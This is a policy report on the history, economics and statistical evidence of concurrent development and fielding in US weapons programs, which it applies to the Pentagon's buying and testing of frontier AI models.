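# What Concurrent Development and Fielding of Weapons Teaches about Buying Frontier AI for the Military

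## What concurrency is and how weapons and AI models are bought and tested

Concurrency means producing or fielding a weapon while it is still being developed and tested. The United States has used it in wartime since the First World War and often in peacetime since the 1960s, mainly to save time. The danger is that later tests will find faults in equipment the armed forces already own, which must then be retrofitted, or modified after it has been built.

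Since 2025 the Pentagon has also been buying access to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Developers replace these models every few months, so a military has no finished product to wait for. The old dispute in weapons buying over whether to buy a system that is still changing now applies to AI too. What can a buyer of AI learn from the weapons that armed forces bought while they were still changing?

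The Pentagon is under pressure to hurry because its major weapon programs are expensive and slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon plans to invest over $2.4 trillion in its costliest weapon programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for the 82 programs GAO examined in 2019.

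### Phases, tests and the first production lots

A US weapons program moves through phases, and senior officials must approve each move to the next. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes the sequence as it stood near the end of the Cold War. Some phases have new names (full-scale development is now "engineering and manufacturing development"), and faster alternatives now exist, but large programs still follow roughly the same order.

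| Phase | What happens | Decision that opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept exploration | The program office compares ways of meeting a military need and drafts first specifications, costs and schedules | Milestone 0 |
| Demonstration and validation | Contractors build prototypes to show that the main parts can work | Milestone I |
| Full-scale development | Engineers complete the design, build test items and put them through their tests | Milestone II |
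| Production | Factories build small first lots, then full quantities | Milestone III, sometimes split into a low-rate decision (IIIa) and a full-rate decision (IIIb) |

Commanders care most about the date of initial operational capability, when the first unit has the equipment and the training to use it. For a new aircraft, this is when a squadron begins operations.

Two kinds of testing matter in this report. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications under controlled conditions, and contractors do part of it themselves. Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can do the mission with the system under realistic conditions. A radar might detect its target at the specified range when an engineer operates it, but still be of little use to a tired crew when an enemy jams it. The government also runs live-fire tests to check whether a system survives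 attack and whether its own weapons do the damage they should.

Low-rate initial production, the manufacture of the first small lots, comes between development and full production. These lots supply realistic test items and let the factory work out its methods, so programs normally include a modest overlap between development and production. Glass observed that the Pentagon cancels few programs once it has approved low-rate production, so the study counted that approval as the start of production.

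Program offices often blame testing for delays. GAO thinks the delays mostly happen because programs start with optimistic assumptions about how the design will perform, which tests then show to be wrong. If GAO is right, moving production ahead of the tests doesn't fix the design's faults and increases the number of units built with them.

### The Pentagon's independent test office

Program managers and contractors have reasons to want good test results, so in 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to advise the secretary of defense and report to Congress. The services' own test organizations run the tests under the director's oversight.

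Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the body of federal law on the armed forces, gives the director powers over major programs. Operational testing cannot begin until the director approves the plan, including its funding, in writing. The director also decides how many units the Pentagon must buy for the tests. Afterwards, the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the same report as the secretary, without changes. The contractor's employees may take part only in the roles they would fill in combat, and a computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

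The office has recently lost much of its staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts in May 2025, arguing that the office did redundant work outside its legal duties and slowed the fielding of good systems. Former senior officials objected that the Pentagon was giving up independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found several causes for this drop besides the staff cuts.

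The audit partly supports Hegseth's case, since GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. But it also found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Coverage of fast-track programs is especially thin. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that the office had 15 of roughly 110 such programs on its list in February 2026.

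Outsiders can also now see less of the office's work. In August 2026 two members of Congress demanded an explanation after the office removed its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon cited operational security. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that only the links had been removed and that the annual reports were still reachable on August 17, and it posted its own copies.

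### What counts as concurrency

In *History of Concurrency*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Foote (1986) found that acquisition staff used "concurrency" in four ways. The first three were developing a backup technology in parallel with the main one, developing separate subsystems at the same time, and sharing production between partners. The fourth, which caused the arguments about concurrency, was overlapping activities that depend on one another and would normally come in sequence.

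In this report, concurrency means producing or fielding a system while still developing or testing it. It comes in degrees, and Glass measured it by the share of initial operational testing that remained when production began. It can also be unplanned. One of the 20 Air Force managers whom Foote interviewed pointed out that overlap builds up as a program nears its promised date, because the development milestones slip while the fielding date stays the same.

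Concurrency is different from prototyping, though people often confuse the two. A prototype is built to learn from, and a buyer who tests and rejects it loses only the cost of the experiment. In the 1970s the Air Force flew competing prototypes against each other before choosing its lightweight fighter, so it could learn from them before production. But a program that builds a prototype is still concurrent if the buyer orders a fleet before the prototype has flown its tests.

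In incremental delivery, the developer finishes a modest version, tests it, hands it over and then starts on a better one. Software companies speak of a minimum viable product, a first version with just enough capability to be useful. GAO recommends this approach to the Pentagon, with testers and users involved in every round. Work on the second version overlaps with use of the first, but nobody in the field depends on the unfinished part. If a version goes out before its own tests are complete, the program has become concurrent, even if its plan calls it incremental.

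An upgrade adds something to a product that already works, whereas a retrofit repairs a flaw that testing should have caught. The two can be hard to tell apart in official records. Glass had to leave both in the figures for cost growth because the Pentagon's reports to Congress did not separate engineering changes that fixed a weapon from those that improved it. An upgrade can also be concurrent. The Army's modernized CH-47 transport helicopter was a new version of a proven machine, but production began with two thirds of its initial operational testing still to be done. Whatever the label, what matters is whether the version that troops receive had finished its tests when the buyer committed to it.

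### Six decades of changing policy

American policy on concurrency has gone back and forth, usually in reaction to the most recent failure. There was little debate in wartime. During the First World War the Navy developed and produced depth charges within four months to fight German submarines. The Manhattan Project compressed the design, development and production of the atomic bomb into three years. Its director, General Leslie Groves, began research, construction and operation of an enormous plant at the same time, without a pilot plant to learn from.

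When the wars ended, the services mostly went back to developing weapons first and producing them afterward. The exceptions did not always go well. In the 1950s, B-47 bombers went straight from the production line to a modification line. In the middle of that decade, the Air Force began to restrict production for 18 to 24 months while testing caught up.

Fear of Soviet missiles brought overlap back. Major General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, coined the term "concurrency" in early 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. A committee under the mathematician John von Neumann had already recommended that the Air Force run the phases of missile development at the same time, following a detailed plan and under a nearly independent agency. The Thor missile entered development in December 1955 and was in service by June 1959.

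Foote argues that the independent agency mattered more than the overlap, and that later programs copied only the overlap. The B-70 bomber, the Skybolt missile and the DynaSoar spaceplane had Schriever's compressed schedules without the autonomy or the political backing, and none of them succeeded. This reading is plausible, but it rests on only a handful of cases. The missile program also had priority for funding and pursued alternatives for each difficult technology, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from the way Schriever organized it.

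Under Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, overlap became part of ordinary contracting. Total package procurement put development and production of a weapon into a single fixed-price contract, signed when the weapon existed only on paper. It was meant to make contractors bear the risk of their own promises. The best-known result was the C-5A transport aircraft. McNamara insisted that it enter service by the end of 1969, which cut 21 months from the schedule. Cracks appeared in the wings in July 1969, six months after the Air Force had agreed to buy a second lot. An expensive modification program followed, and the losses nearly bankrupted the manufacturer, Lockheed. Inflation and poor management also contributed, so the C-5A is weaker evidence against overlap than its reputation suggests.

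David Packard, who became deputy secretary of defense in 1969, reviewed the programs of the previous decade and concluded that nearly all the troubled ones shared a fault: "production had been started before engineering development was finished". The remedy was "fly before buy", which meant testing prototypes successfully before starting production. A presidential panel endorsed a general rule against such overlap in 1970.

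The services were slow to comply. In April 1970 the Navy told Congress that separating development from production on the F-14 fighter would interrupt production for 12 months and cost an extra $896 million. Congress was then considering a request to fund operational F-14s, although the aircraft would not fly until the following January. By March 1971 Packard had softened the rule to require that development be complete before any "substantial commitment to production", which allowed production at a low rate.

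Programs became more sequential in the 1970s and then drew complaints for taking too long. In 1977 the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, reviewed some 60 programs going back to 1940. It found no clear link between overlap and poor results and advised the Pentagon to permit overlap again, with the amount depending on technical risk and national urgency. The finding was important, but the board did not publish detailed data or definitions, so Glass could not use its figures for comparison a decade later.

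The Pentagon followed the advice anyway. It planned new weapons with heavy overlap, including the M-1 tank, the B-1B bomber and an Army anti-aircraft gun known as DIVAD. William Perry, the official who had commissioned the board's study, soon found how hard it was to stop halfway. He later recalled a bitter fight with the Army, which wanted to move the M-1 into high-rate production though its test results did not support this.

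Policy reversed again after the Pentagon canceled DIVAD in August 1985 and the B-1B had problems with its defensive electronics. Packard returned to lead a presidential commission, which in June 1986 again recommended competing prototypes and early operational tests before production. Congress went further and wrote a limit into the defense authorization act for fiscal 1987. The current version, from 1989, bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational testing is complete.

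Congress limited how much the Pentagon could buy before the tests were complete, but left concurrency legal. The U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to complete the test and send the director's report to Congress, but it does not require the weapon to pass or forbid troops to use it early. If the Pentagon decides on operational use before the full-rate decision, the director must report as soon as practicable afterwards. Defense regulations of the 1980s continued to direct the services to save time through concurrency where the risk allowed it.

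### How a frontier AI model is made and delivered

A frontier AI model is a very large neural network, which in practice is a huge set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Developers make it in two stages. In pretraining, thousands of specialized chips adjust the weights over weeks or months until the network is good at predicting text and other data. In post-training, developers turn this network into a usable assistant with example answers, ratings of its replies and practice on tasks that a computer can score. Developers can redo post-training without repeating pretraining, so several released models may share one pretrained network.

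Engineers specify a missile's range before it is built, but an AI developer has to discover many of a model's abilities after training it. Some of that work uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scored answers, and some uses red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke mistakes or dangerous behavior. These tests serve roughly the same purpose as developmental testing. They cannot establish whether a logistics clerk or an intelligence analyst works better and more safely with the model when using military documents on a military network. That requires an operational test with the buyer's own people and conditions.

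A model version is one fixed state of a model. An update replaces it with another version that may behave differently, even if it is better on average. The weights are only part of the system a user interacts with. The host adds standing instructions, filters that block some requests and replies, and often tools for searching documents or running code. Changing any of these can change the answers while the model's name stays the same. Most models' answers are also partly random, so one good answer to a test question is weak evidence that the next answer will be good.

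Most customers never have the weights and instead send requests over a network to computers that the developer or a cloud company operates. Government customers may use data centers reserved for government work. Some developers publish their weights, so a buyer can run the model on its own machines, disconnected from the internet if necessary. Either way, a US agency needs an authority to operate, which is the formal security approval to use the system on a government network.

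Where a model runs largely determines who controls when it changes. If the developer hosts it, a general product name often refers to whichever version the developer currently offers, so the model can change from one day to the next. A customer may be able to request a specific version by its full name until the developer retires it. A buyer that runs the model on its own machines can keep one version for years, but it will also keep that version's faults and fall behind an adversary who updates.

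A buyer can freeze a version of an AI model but can't buy a final one. By the time military staff start using a model, the developer is usually working on its successor, while users are still finding weaknesses in the current version that its makers missed. By the time a long operational test ends, the version that passed may be close to retirement. If the military skips the test, its staff will be using a version that nobody has tried under their conditions.

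A developer would probably call the stream of updates incremental delivery, and that is accurate if the buyer tests each version on its own missions before switching users to it. This testing includes regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version to see whether anything has stopped working. If the host replaces a model that people already rely on and the testing comes later, the buyer is practicing concurrency, even though no factory is involved. The limit that Congress set in the 1980s offers little protection here. It applies to major weapon systems and works by limiting how many units are built before testing ends, but one set of weights can serve a whole department from its first day.

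## When overlapping development and fielding should pay, in theory

Supporters and critics of concurrency agree that it can deliver a weapon sooner and lead to retrofits later. They disagree about how much the time saved is worth and how bad the retrofits will be.

### What overlap can gain

The main benefit is that weapons reach troops sooner. Glass gives the example of the Pershing II missile, which the United States placed in Europe in the early 1980s to counter Soviet missiles already there. In wartime, faster fielding can save lives. *Devaluing the Concurrency*, a 2011 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cites the rapid purchase of $25 billion worth of mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) for Iraq and Afghanistan. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Congress, "Every month troops go without MRAPs could indeed ..."

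A faster program also gives a weapon more useful years before it becomes obsolete. If a fighter takes 12 years to field, much of its technology may be 12 years old when it enters service, and adversaries will have had that long to prepare for it.

Overlap can also save money. A contractor that goes straight from development into production keeps its workforce together, may pay less overhead, and still has its design engineers there to help plan the factory's work. Glass adds that a tight schedule discourages design changes and gives officials fewer chances to make arbitrary budget adjustments, which can disrupt a program and raise its total cost.

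The Lexington Institute's *In Praise Of Concurrency* makes the most enthusiastic case. It argues that early production exposes manufacturing problems while designers can still respond to them. Workers get better with practice, and troops who have the equipment find ways to improve it and new tactics for using it. The institute answers critics who cite the cost of retrofits by arguing that these affect only the early units, whereas a better production process makes nearly all the units cheaper. It concedes that the F-35 fighter, with three variants and much new technology, was not the best candidate for this approach.

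Savings are a weaker reason to start production early than they seem, because workers' speed depends largely on how many units they have built. A program that waits for its tests gets most of the same savings later. It does miss the chance to learn from the factory and the field while the design can still change, but most of that learning comes from the first few units. The factory learns much less from building the fiftieth aircraft than from building the first, yet the fiftieth costs about as much to retrofit. Feedback is therefore a much better reason to build a small early batch than to build a fleet.

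### What overlap can cost

Besides requiring retrofits, a serious design fault may force the contractor to stop the production line while engineers work out the change. Glass points out that stopping can delay a program more than waiting for the tests would have. The Pentagon approved production of the B-1B bomber about three years before developmental testing was due to end, and serious problems emerged several years after production began. Glass says only that overlap may have caused some of them or made them worse.

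A flaw can also do harm before anyone finds it. A crew may crash, or commanders may plan a defense around a weapon that doesn't work, and a later retrofit can't undo either. The Lexington Institute objects to testers judging early versions by the standards for the final one. The objection is fair for an aircraft that only trains pilots, but an early version used in combat faces the same enemy as the final one would.

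The buyer also loses much of its power to cancel. Once a factory is running, canceling means writing off the units already delivered and laying off the people who build them. Officials may keep paying to fix a program they would never have approved if they had seen the test results first. The Pentagon did cancel the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, but only after buying 146 of them.

### Models from product development

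Commercial manufacturers also have to decide how much to overlap. *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) quotes a car executive who compared designing a car to building a house. If you wait for the walls before planning the kitchen, you lose time, but if you plan it from the architect's first sketches, you will probably plan it twice. The paper cites earlier research which found that such rework can take up to half of a company's engineering capacity.

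Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, tried to specify when development tasks should overlap, in place of the common advice to overlap them as much as possible. Their model, which they illustrated with electronic pagers and car doors, has an upstream task, such as designing a door, and a downstream task that needs the result, such as making the dies that stamp the door. At first the designers know a dimension, say the depth of the door handle, only as a range, which narrows as they work.

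Two properties determine whether the downstream team should start early. "Evolution" is how quickly the range narrows to a final value, and "downstream sensitivity" is how long the downstream team needs to absorb a change. Overlap generally works best when evolution is fast and sensitivity is low, and waiting is usually better when the reverse is true. Managers can also freeze the design before it has settled, but the product may be worse.

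*Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1998) presents a related model in which upstream engineers pass on an exact design and then keep changing it. Later changes cause more rework because the downstream team has finished more of its work. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that designing a product takes 12 months, preparing the factory takes another 12, and the designers make 24 changes in all. Each change made after the factory work has started adds a tenth of a month of rework for every month of factory work already done. The factory team starts five months before the design is finished.

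| When the 24 changes come | Net time saved by a five-month overlap |
|---|---|
| Mostly early, falling steadily to none by the end | 4.3 months |
| At an even rate | 2.5 months |
| Mostly late, rising steadily from none at the start | 0.7 months |

The time saved also depends on the length of the overlap. If changes come at an even rate of *m* per month, and each requires *k* months of rework per month of progress already made, then an overlap of *x* months saves *x* − *mkx*²/2 months. The time gained grows in proportion to the overlap, but the rework grows with the square of the overlap. Here *m* is 2 and *k* is 0.1, so a five-month overlap saves the most time, a ten-month overlap saves nothing, and anything longer delays the product. In the full model, the teams can also reduce rework by meeting more often, though meetings take time.

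Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, studied 140 completed projects in several electronics industries. They found that overlap shortened projects more when the company could resolve its uncertainty early, as the models predict. This is useful evidence about completion time, but it leaves out the cost of rework, and a sample of completed projects can't show how often overlap contributed to a project's failure.

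Terwiesch and Loch also found that testing seemed to delay projects that resolved their uncertainty quickly, as Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2013) report in *Improving overlapping between testing and design in engineering product development processes*. This finding favors the advocates of speed. The teams on such projects probably had little left to learn from more tests. A buyer of a slightly modified version of a proven truck may be in the same position.

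Conditions for overlap are usually worse for new weapons. Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017) studied a British diesel-engine maker in *A Method for Improving Overlapping of Testing and Design*. They argue that testing differs from the design work described in most models of overlap, because design gradually refines a value, whereas a test can suddenly reveal an unexpected flaw. At this company, most changes came toward the end of long tests and required substantial redesign, which is the worst case for overlap. One endurance test ran for 1,000 hours and took six months, including the time to obtain parts and build the engine. The company overlapped testing and design anyway because it had delivery dates to meet and had to order parts for the next stage. It relied partly on computer simulations to reduce the risk.

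Operational testing of a weapon also comes late, and it can reveal problems that no specification covered. Fixing them in hardware may mean taking apart finished units. In the models, the case for overlap is therefore much stronger for new versions of proven machines and for parts that are easy to replace than for an aircraft built around new technology.

### An expected-cost comparison

Loch and Terwiesch's model minimizes the time needed to finish a product. An armed force also has to count the cost of retrofits and the harm done by flaws. In its simplest form, the comparison is that overlap pays if

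*V* > *p* × (*n* × *r* + *H*)

where *V* is the value of the time gained, including any savings from a steady workforce, and *p* is the chance of a serious flaw. The number of units built before testers find the flaw is *n*, the cost of retrofitting each one is *r*, and *H* is the harm done in the meantime, expressed in money. The right-hand side is the expected cost, meaning the average over many such programs. It excludes the cost of redesigning the faulty part, which the buyer would have to pay either way.

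In this example, which uses invented numbers, an air force is buying a new fighter. Overlap would equip the first squadron two years sooner, and commanders value each year at $400 million, so *V* is $800 million. The chance of a serious flaw is 50 percent. The factory builds 20 aircraft in its first year, 40 in its second and 80 in its third. If there is a serious flaw, testers find it at the end of the second year, when 60 aircraft need retrofits at $12 million each. Crashes and groundings have cost another $100 million by then. A flaw would therefore cost $820 million, and the expected cost is half of that, $410 million. This is $390 million less than *V*, so overlap is the better choice.

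The table changes the assumptions, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Assumption | Value of time gained | Expected cost of a flaw | Net benefit of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 800 | 410 | 390 |
| The chance of a flaw is 90 percent | 800 | 738 | 62 |
| Testers find the flaw a year later, with 140 aircraft built | 800 | 890 | −90 |
| Testers find it a year later, but a software change fixes it for $1 million per aircraft | 800 | 120 | 680 |
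| Each year gained is worth only $150 million | 300 | 410 | −110 |
| A flaw would cancel 18 months of the time gained | 500 | 410 | 90 |
| A flaw would cancel 18 months of the time gained, and its chance is 60 percent | 440 | 492 | −52 |

A one-year delay in finding the flaw is enough to make overlapping worse than waiting, because the factory builds more aircraft in its third year than in the first two combined. The chance of a flaw would have to rise from 50 to about 98 percent to have the same effect. The buyer also has more control over the number of aircraft built than over the chance of a flaw. If it held production at 20 a year, it would have only 60 to retrofit at the end of the third year, and the first squadron would still get its aircraft early. This is the reasoning behind low-rate initial production.

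The chance of a flaw matters much more if fixing it also uses up the time gained. Overlap then costs more and delivers less, and a rise in that chance from 50 to 60 percent is enough to make overlap a bad choice. A flaw that nobody can fix is worse still. If each aircraft costs $80 million, even a 10 percent chance of having to scrap all 60 adds $480 million to the expected cost, which reverses the result of the original example.

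Cheap repairs strengthen the case for overlapping development and fielding. When a host can replace every copy of a program at once, as it can with an AI model, the number of copies hardly affects the cost of repairing a flaw, though it may greatly affect how much harm the flaw does before it is repaired.

A real aircraft has many flaws, so an analyst would have to add up the expected cost of each. The value of having the aircraft sooner is the hardest number to estimate, and an advocate can justify almost any amount of overlap by setting it high enough. It may be more honest to calculate the value at which overlap breaks even, which in the original example is $205 million for each year gained. Commanders can then ask whether they would give up that much from the rest of their budget to have the squadron a year sooner.

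### Who gains from an early commitment

The people who push for early production rarely pay for the retrofits. Glass observes that program managers may use overlap to make up for earlier delays, or to ensure they are still in charge when the weapon reaches the troops. If a flaw turns up three years later, a successor may have to deal with it. Contractors want the government to commit production money as soon as possible. In the imaginary program, the contractor starts selling aircraft sooner whether or not they have a flaw. If testers find one after 140 aircraft and the government pays for the retrofits, the contractor gets another $1.68 billion of work.

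Legislators have a similar reason to favor early production. A factory provides jobs that voters can see, and once it opens, stopping production would mean closing it. Each of these people can believe in the weapon and still prefer a schedule that is bad for the buyer as a whole.

Testers and auditors may have the opposite bias, toward delay. They can expect blame if they miss a flaw, but probably not if troops go without a weapon during another year of trials. So their objections aren't conclusive either, although they have no sales or delivery date to protect.

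One possible remedy is to make the contractor pay. The Pentagon tried this with the C-5A transport and nearly bankrupted Lockheed. In 2011 it tried to move more of the F-35's cost risk to the same company, by then Lockheed Martin. The Washington Examiner piece objected that the government causes most cost growth by changing its requirements and funding. If officials could pass on the whole bill, they would have even less reason to avoid such changes. That's a good argument for sharing the risk, but not for leaving most of it with the government.

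The numbers in the comparison also come largely from people who want the program to go ahead. GAO's finding that programs start with optimistic assumptions suggests that their estimates of *p* will be too low. When Glass wrote, Congress had little to check these estimates against, because the Pentagon did not submit an alternative plan without overlap. Glass suggested that Congress could require one for highly concurrent, high-priority programs, updated as the tests proceed. Preparing it would take substantial work, but legislators could see how much time the overlap was supposed to save before paying for it.

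## Statistical comparisons across weapon programs

Officials deciding whether production should overlap with testing must guess most of the numbers they need. They can improve their guesses by checking whether past programs with more overlap ran later, or further over budget, than the rest. Several analysts have made this comparison, usually with very few programs.

### Fourteen weapons from the 1970s

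Glass compared 14 major weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the troops. The Pentagon had no standard measure of concurrency, so Glass made one from the dates of initial operational testing, the first round of realistic trials:

concurrency = (end of testing − production approval) / (end of testing − start of testing) × 100

Suppose a program plans 20 months of testing and expects approval for low-rate production after eight. Twelve months of testing remain, so its concurrency is 60 percent. Glass would have preferred to count tests instead of months, but the records were incomplete.

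The cost measure is the current unit cost as a percentage of the original estimate, after removing the effects of changes in quantity and in economic forecasts. A program exactly on budget scores 100. The schedule measure is the delay in reaching initial operational capability, as a percentage of the time originally planned between the start of full-scale development and that capability. The Copperhead artillery shell was 41 months late on a plan of about 49 months, a delay of 84 percent.

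| Program | Concurrency (%) | Delay (% of planned time) | Unit cost (% of baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpoon missile | 100 | 69 | 228 |
| Patriot missile | 83 | 24 | 256 |
| CH-47 helicopter | 67 | 22 | 141 |
| Copperhead shell | 67 | 84 | 527 |
| Average, high concurrency | 79 | 49 | 288 |
| Bradley fighting vehicle | 55 | 120 | 389 |
| I2R Maverick missile | 50 | 100 | 249 |
| UH-60 helicopter | 50 | 1 | 232 |
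| M-1 tank | 39 | 6 | 176 |
| Phalanx gun | 33 | 126 | 118 |
| Average, medium concurrency | 45 | 71 | 233 |
| Hellfire missile | 32 | 47 | 172 |
| Stinger missile | 25 | 69 | 300 |
| SH-60 helicopter | 19 | 0 | 174 |
| CH-53 helicopter | 0 | 139 | 133 |
| F/A-18 aircraft | 0 | 38 | 185 |
| Average, low concurrency | 15 | 59 | 193 |

Average cost rises with concurrency, from 193 percent of baseline in the low group to 233 percent in the medium group and 288 percent in the high group, which supports the critics of overlap. Delays show no such pattern. The medium group was the latest, and the CH-53, which planned to finish all its testing before production, had the longest delay of any program. Every program cost more than its baseline, including the two with no planned overlap, so a good deal of the cost growth must have had other causes.

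Glass also calculated correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no straight-line relationship. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The correlation between concurrency and cost growth was 0.38, so concurrency accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth. For delay, Glass printed a correlation of 0.12, which is close to zero, but the figures in the table give −0.12, meaning that the more concurrent programs had slightly shorter delays.

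That last figure and the ones that follow are this reference's own calculations from Glass's table. Without the Copperhead artillery shell, the correlation with cost falls to about 0.33, and the average for the high group drops to 208 percent, below the medium group's. Leaving out the CH-47 instead raises the correlation to 0.46. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the programs and so is less affected by extreme values, is 0.44. The link with cost therefore doesn't depend on the Copperhead result.

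The correlation of 0.38 is still very uncertain because it rests on only 14 programs, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.76. In a linear fit, each additional 10 points of concurrency is associated with costs about 15 percentage points of baseline higher, but the interval runs from 8 points lower to 37 points higher. The data are consistent with concurrency causing severe cost increases and also with it having no effect on cost.

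A study this small would probably also miss a real effect. If the true correlation were 0.38, a sample of 14 programs would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in four. An analyst would need around 50 programs for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The weak result therefore gives little support to advocates of overlap.

Glass's formula also leaves out the number of units built before testers found the flaw, even though the retrofit bill in the expected-cost comparison depended on that number. A program that builds five missiles during its last year of testing can get the same score as one that builds 500, although the second is taking a much bigger risk.

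### The 1977 review and the record of "fly before buy"

The Defense Science Board's 1977 review covered a much larger sample of 62 programs. Glass reports that the review found no correlation between concurrency and success in meeting goals for cost, schedule or performance. If the board had measured everything well and found a correlation of exactly zero, 62 programs would have been enough to rule out a true correlation above about 0.25, which would be better evidence than Glass's table.

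Without the board's data and definitions, nobody can judge how accurate its measurements were. Measurement errors usually push a correlation toward zero, so a rough classification of 62 very different programs, some from the Second World War, could hide a real effect. The finding deserves less weight than Glass's, which readers can at least check.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, compared weapon programs of the 1970s with those of the 1960s. *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness* (Dews, Smith and colleagues, 1979), written for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, examined 32 programs that had entered full-scale development after Packard introduced "fly before buy". The services had largely complied with the policy, and by 1978 officials approving production had far more test results than their predecessors had in the 1960s.

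On average, the 1970s weapons met their performance goals in the tests completed by then, and scheduled events took 13 percent longer than planned. Costs were 20 percent above plan after adjustment for inflation and quantity, though the median program was only 6 percent over. These programs came 10 to 20 percentage points closer to their cost goals than those of the 1960s. Some of that difference could be due to age, because costs tend to grow as a program matures and many of the 1970s programs were still young. But yearly cost growth was also lower, at 5 to 6 percent compared with 7 to 8 percent for the 1960s programs.

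Dews and colleagues thought it plausible that the reforms were the main reason for the improvement. Even if they were right, the improvement may have come from reforms other than reduced overlap. Packard's policy had ten major elements, including independent cost estimates, better training for managers and more competition between contractors. Costs grew by 16 percent in programs where contractors had competed with actual hardware and by 53 percent in those without such competition, though both groups were small. A comparison of decades can't separate the effects of these changes.

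The RAND study also provides evidence against blaming testing for slow programs. Across 34 aircraft from about 30 years, it found that the time from the start of development to the first production delivery had hardly changed, or had even fallen somewhat, while the time between delivery of the first aircraft and the 200th had more than doubled. The apparent reason was that budgets had not kept up with the rising price of each aircraft, a problem that starting production before the tests are finished does not address.

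The team left three recent aircraft, the A-10, the F-16 and the F-18, out of this trend because each had gone through a separate prototype phase. If that phase counts as part of development, they took longer to field than the trend would predict. If it doesn't, they generally took less time. Whether "fly before buy" slowed these aircraft down therefore depends on whether the prototype phase is included.

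### GAO's comparisons of mature technology and early testing

In 2018 GAO began to test whether programs that followed the practices it recommends had better results. It started with 15 programs that had reached production and added a few each year. The practices concern what a program knows before it makes its next big commitment. Four of the eight turned out to matter in at least one year:

- Before development starts, engineers show that all critical technologies are very close to their final form in a relevant environment.
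- Before development starts, the program also holds its preliminary design review, which checks whether the basic design can meet the requirements.
- By the critical design review, which checks whether the detailed design is ready to build, engineers have released at least 90 percent of the drawings.
- By the same review, the program has tested a prototype of the whole system with its parts working together.

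The table shows, in percentage points, how much less unit costs and schedules grew in programs that followed each practice, according to GAO. A dash means GAO reported no statistically significant benefit.

| Year | Programs | Mature technology (cost / schedule) | Early design review (cost / schedule) | Drawings released (cost / schedule) | Prototype tested (cost / schedule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
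| 2019 | 17 | 29 / 21 | 66 / 47 | – | – |
| 2020 | 21 | – | 47 / 35 | 51 / 40 | – / 30 |
| 2021 | 24 | – | 43 / 34 | 53 / 50 | 29 / 30 |
| 2022 | 27 | – | 36 / 32 | 49 / 46 | 26 / 31 |

In the 2018 analysis, the first three practices were significant, and GAO put the difference in cost growth at 56 to 63 percentage points. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) reports that unit costs fell by an average of 5.4 percent in programs with nearly mature technology and rose by 24 percent in the others. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) reports that schedules grew by 13 percent in programs that had tested an integrated prototype in time and by 43 percent in those that had not.

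The results are less solid than five years of agreement suggest. The analyses cover much the same programs each time, so the later ones partly repeat the earlier ones. Using mature technology is GAO's best-known advice, but its benefit is no longer statistically significant after 2019, perhaps only because the sample was too small to show it.

The 2019 analysis used a 90 percent confidence level, at which roughly one comparison in ten will look significant by chance. Eight practices and two outcomes allow up to 16 comparisons, so one or two chance results would be normal. GAO found more significant results than that, nearly all in the same direction, which is a good reason to take the overall pattern seriously but a weaker reason to trust any one number in the table.

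Some of the groups must also have been very small. In a wider 2021 survey, GAO found that 3 programs had tested an integrated prototype by their critical design review, while 23 had not. If the 24 programs in that year's statistical analysis split similarly, the results for early testers came from two or three programs.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2022) found that programs that tested their critical manufacturing processes on a pilot production line before low-rate production had larger schedule growth than those that didn't. GAO could not explain this result. Perhaps the programs with the most difficult manufacturing were the ones that used a pilot line. But the same kind of explanation could apply to the favorable results, since well-run programs with easy technology may find it easier to release their drawings on time.

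Better forecasting may also explain part of the lower cost growth. Analysts measure growth from an early estimate, often the one made when development starts. If a program holds its design review first, it finds some of the expensive problems before making that estimate, so the estimate is likely to be higher and the later growth smaller. The buyer benefits from a more accurate estimate, but the weapon may not cost any less.

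Of GAO's eight practices, the one most closely related to concurrency is testing a production-representative prototype in its intended environment before production begins. This practice never appears among the statistically significant results. In the 2021 survey, nine programs had done such testing and seven had not, so the lack of a significant result isn't obviously due to having too few programs in one group. But with so few programs overall, a real benefit could easily have gone undetected.

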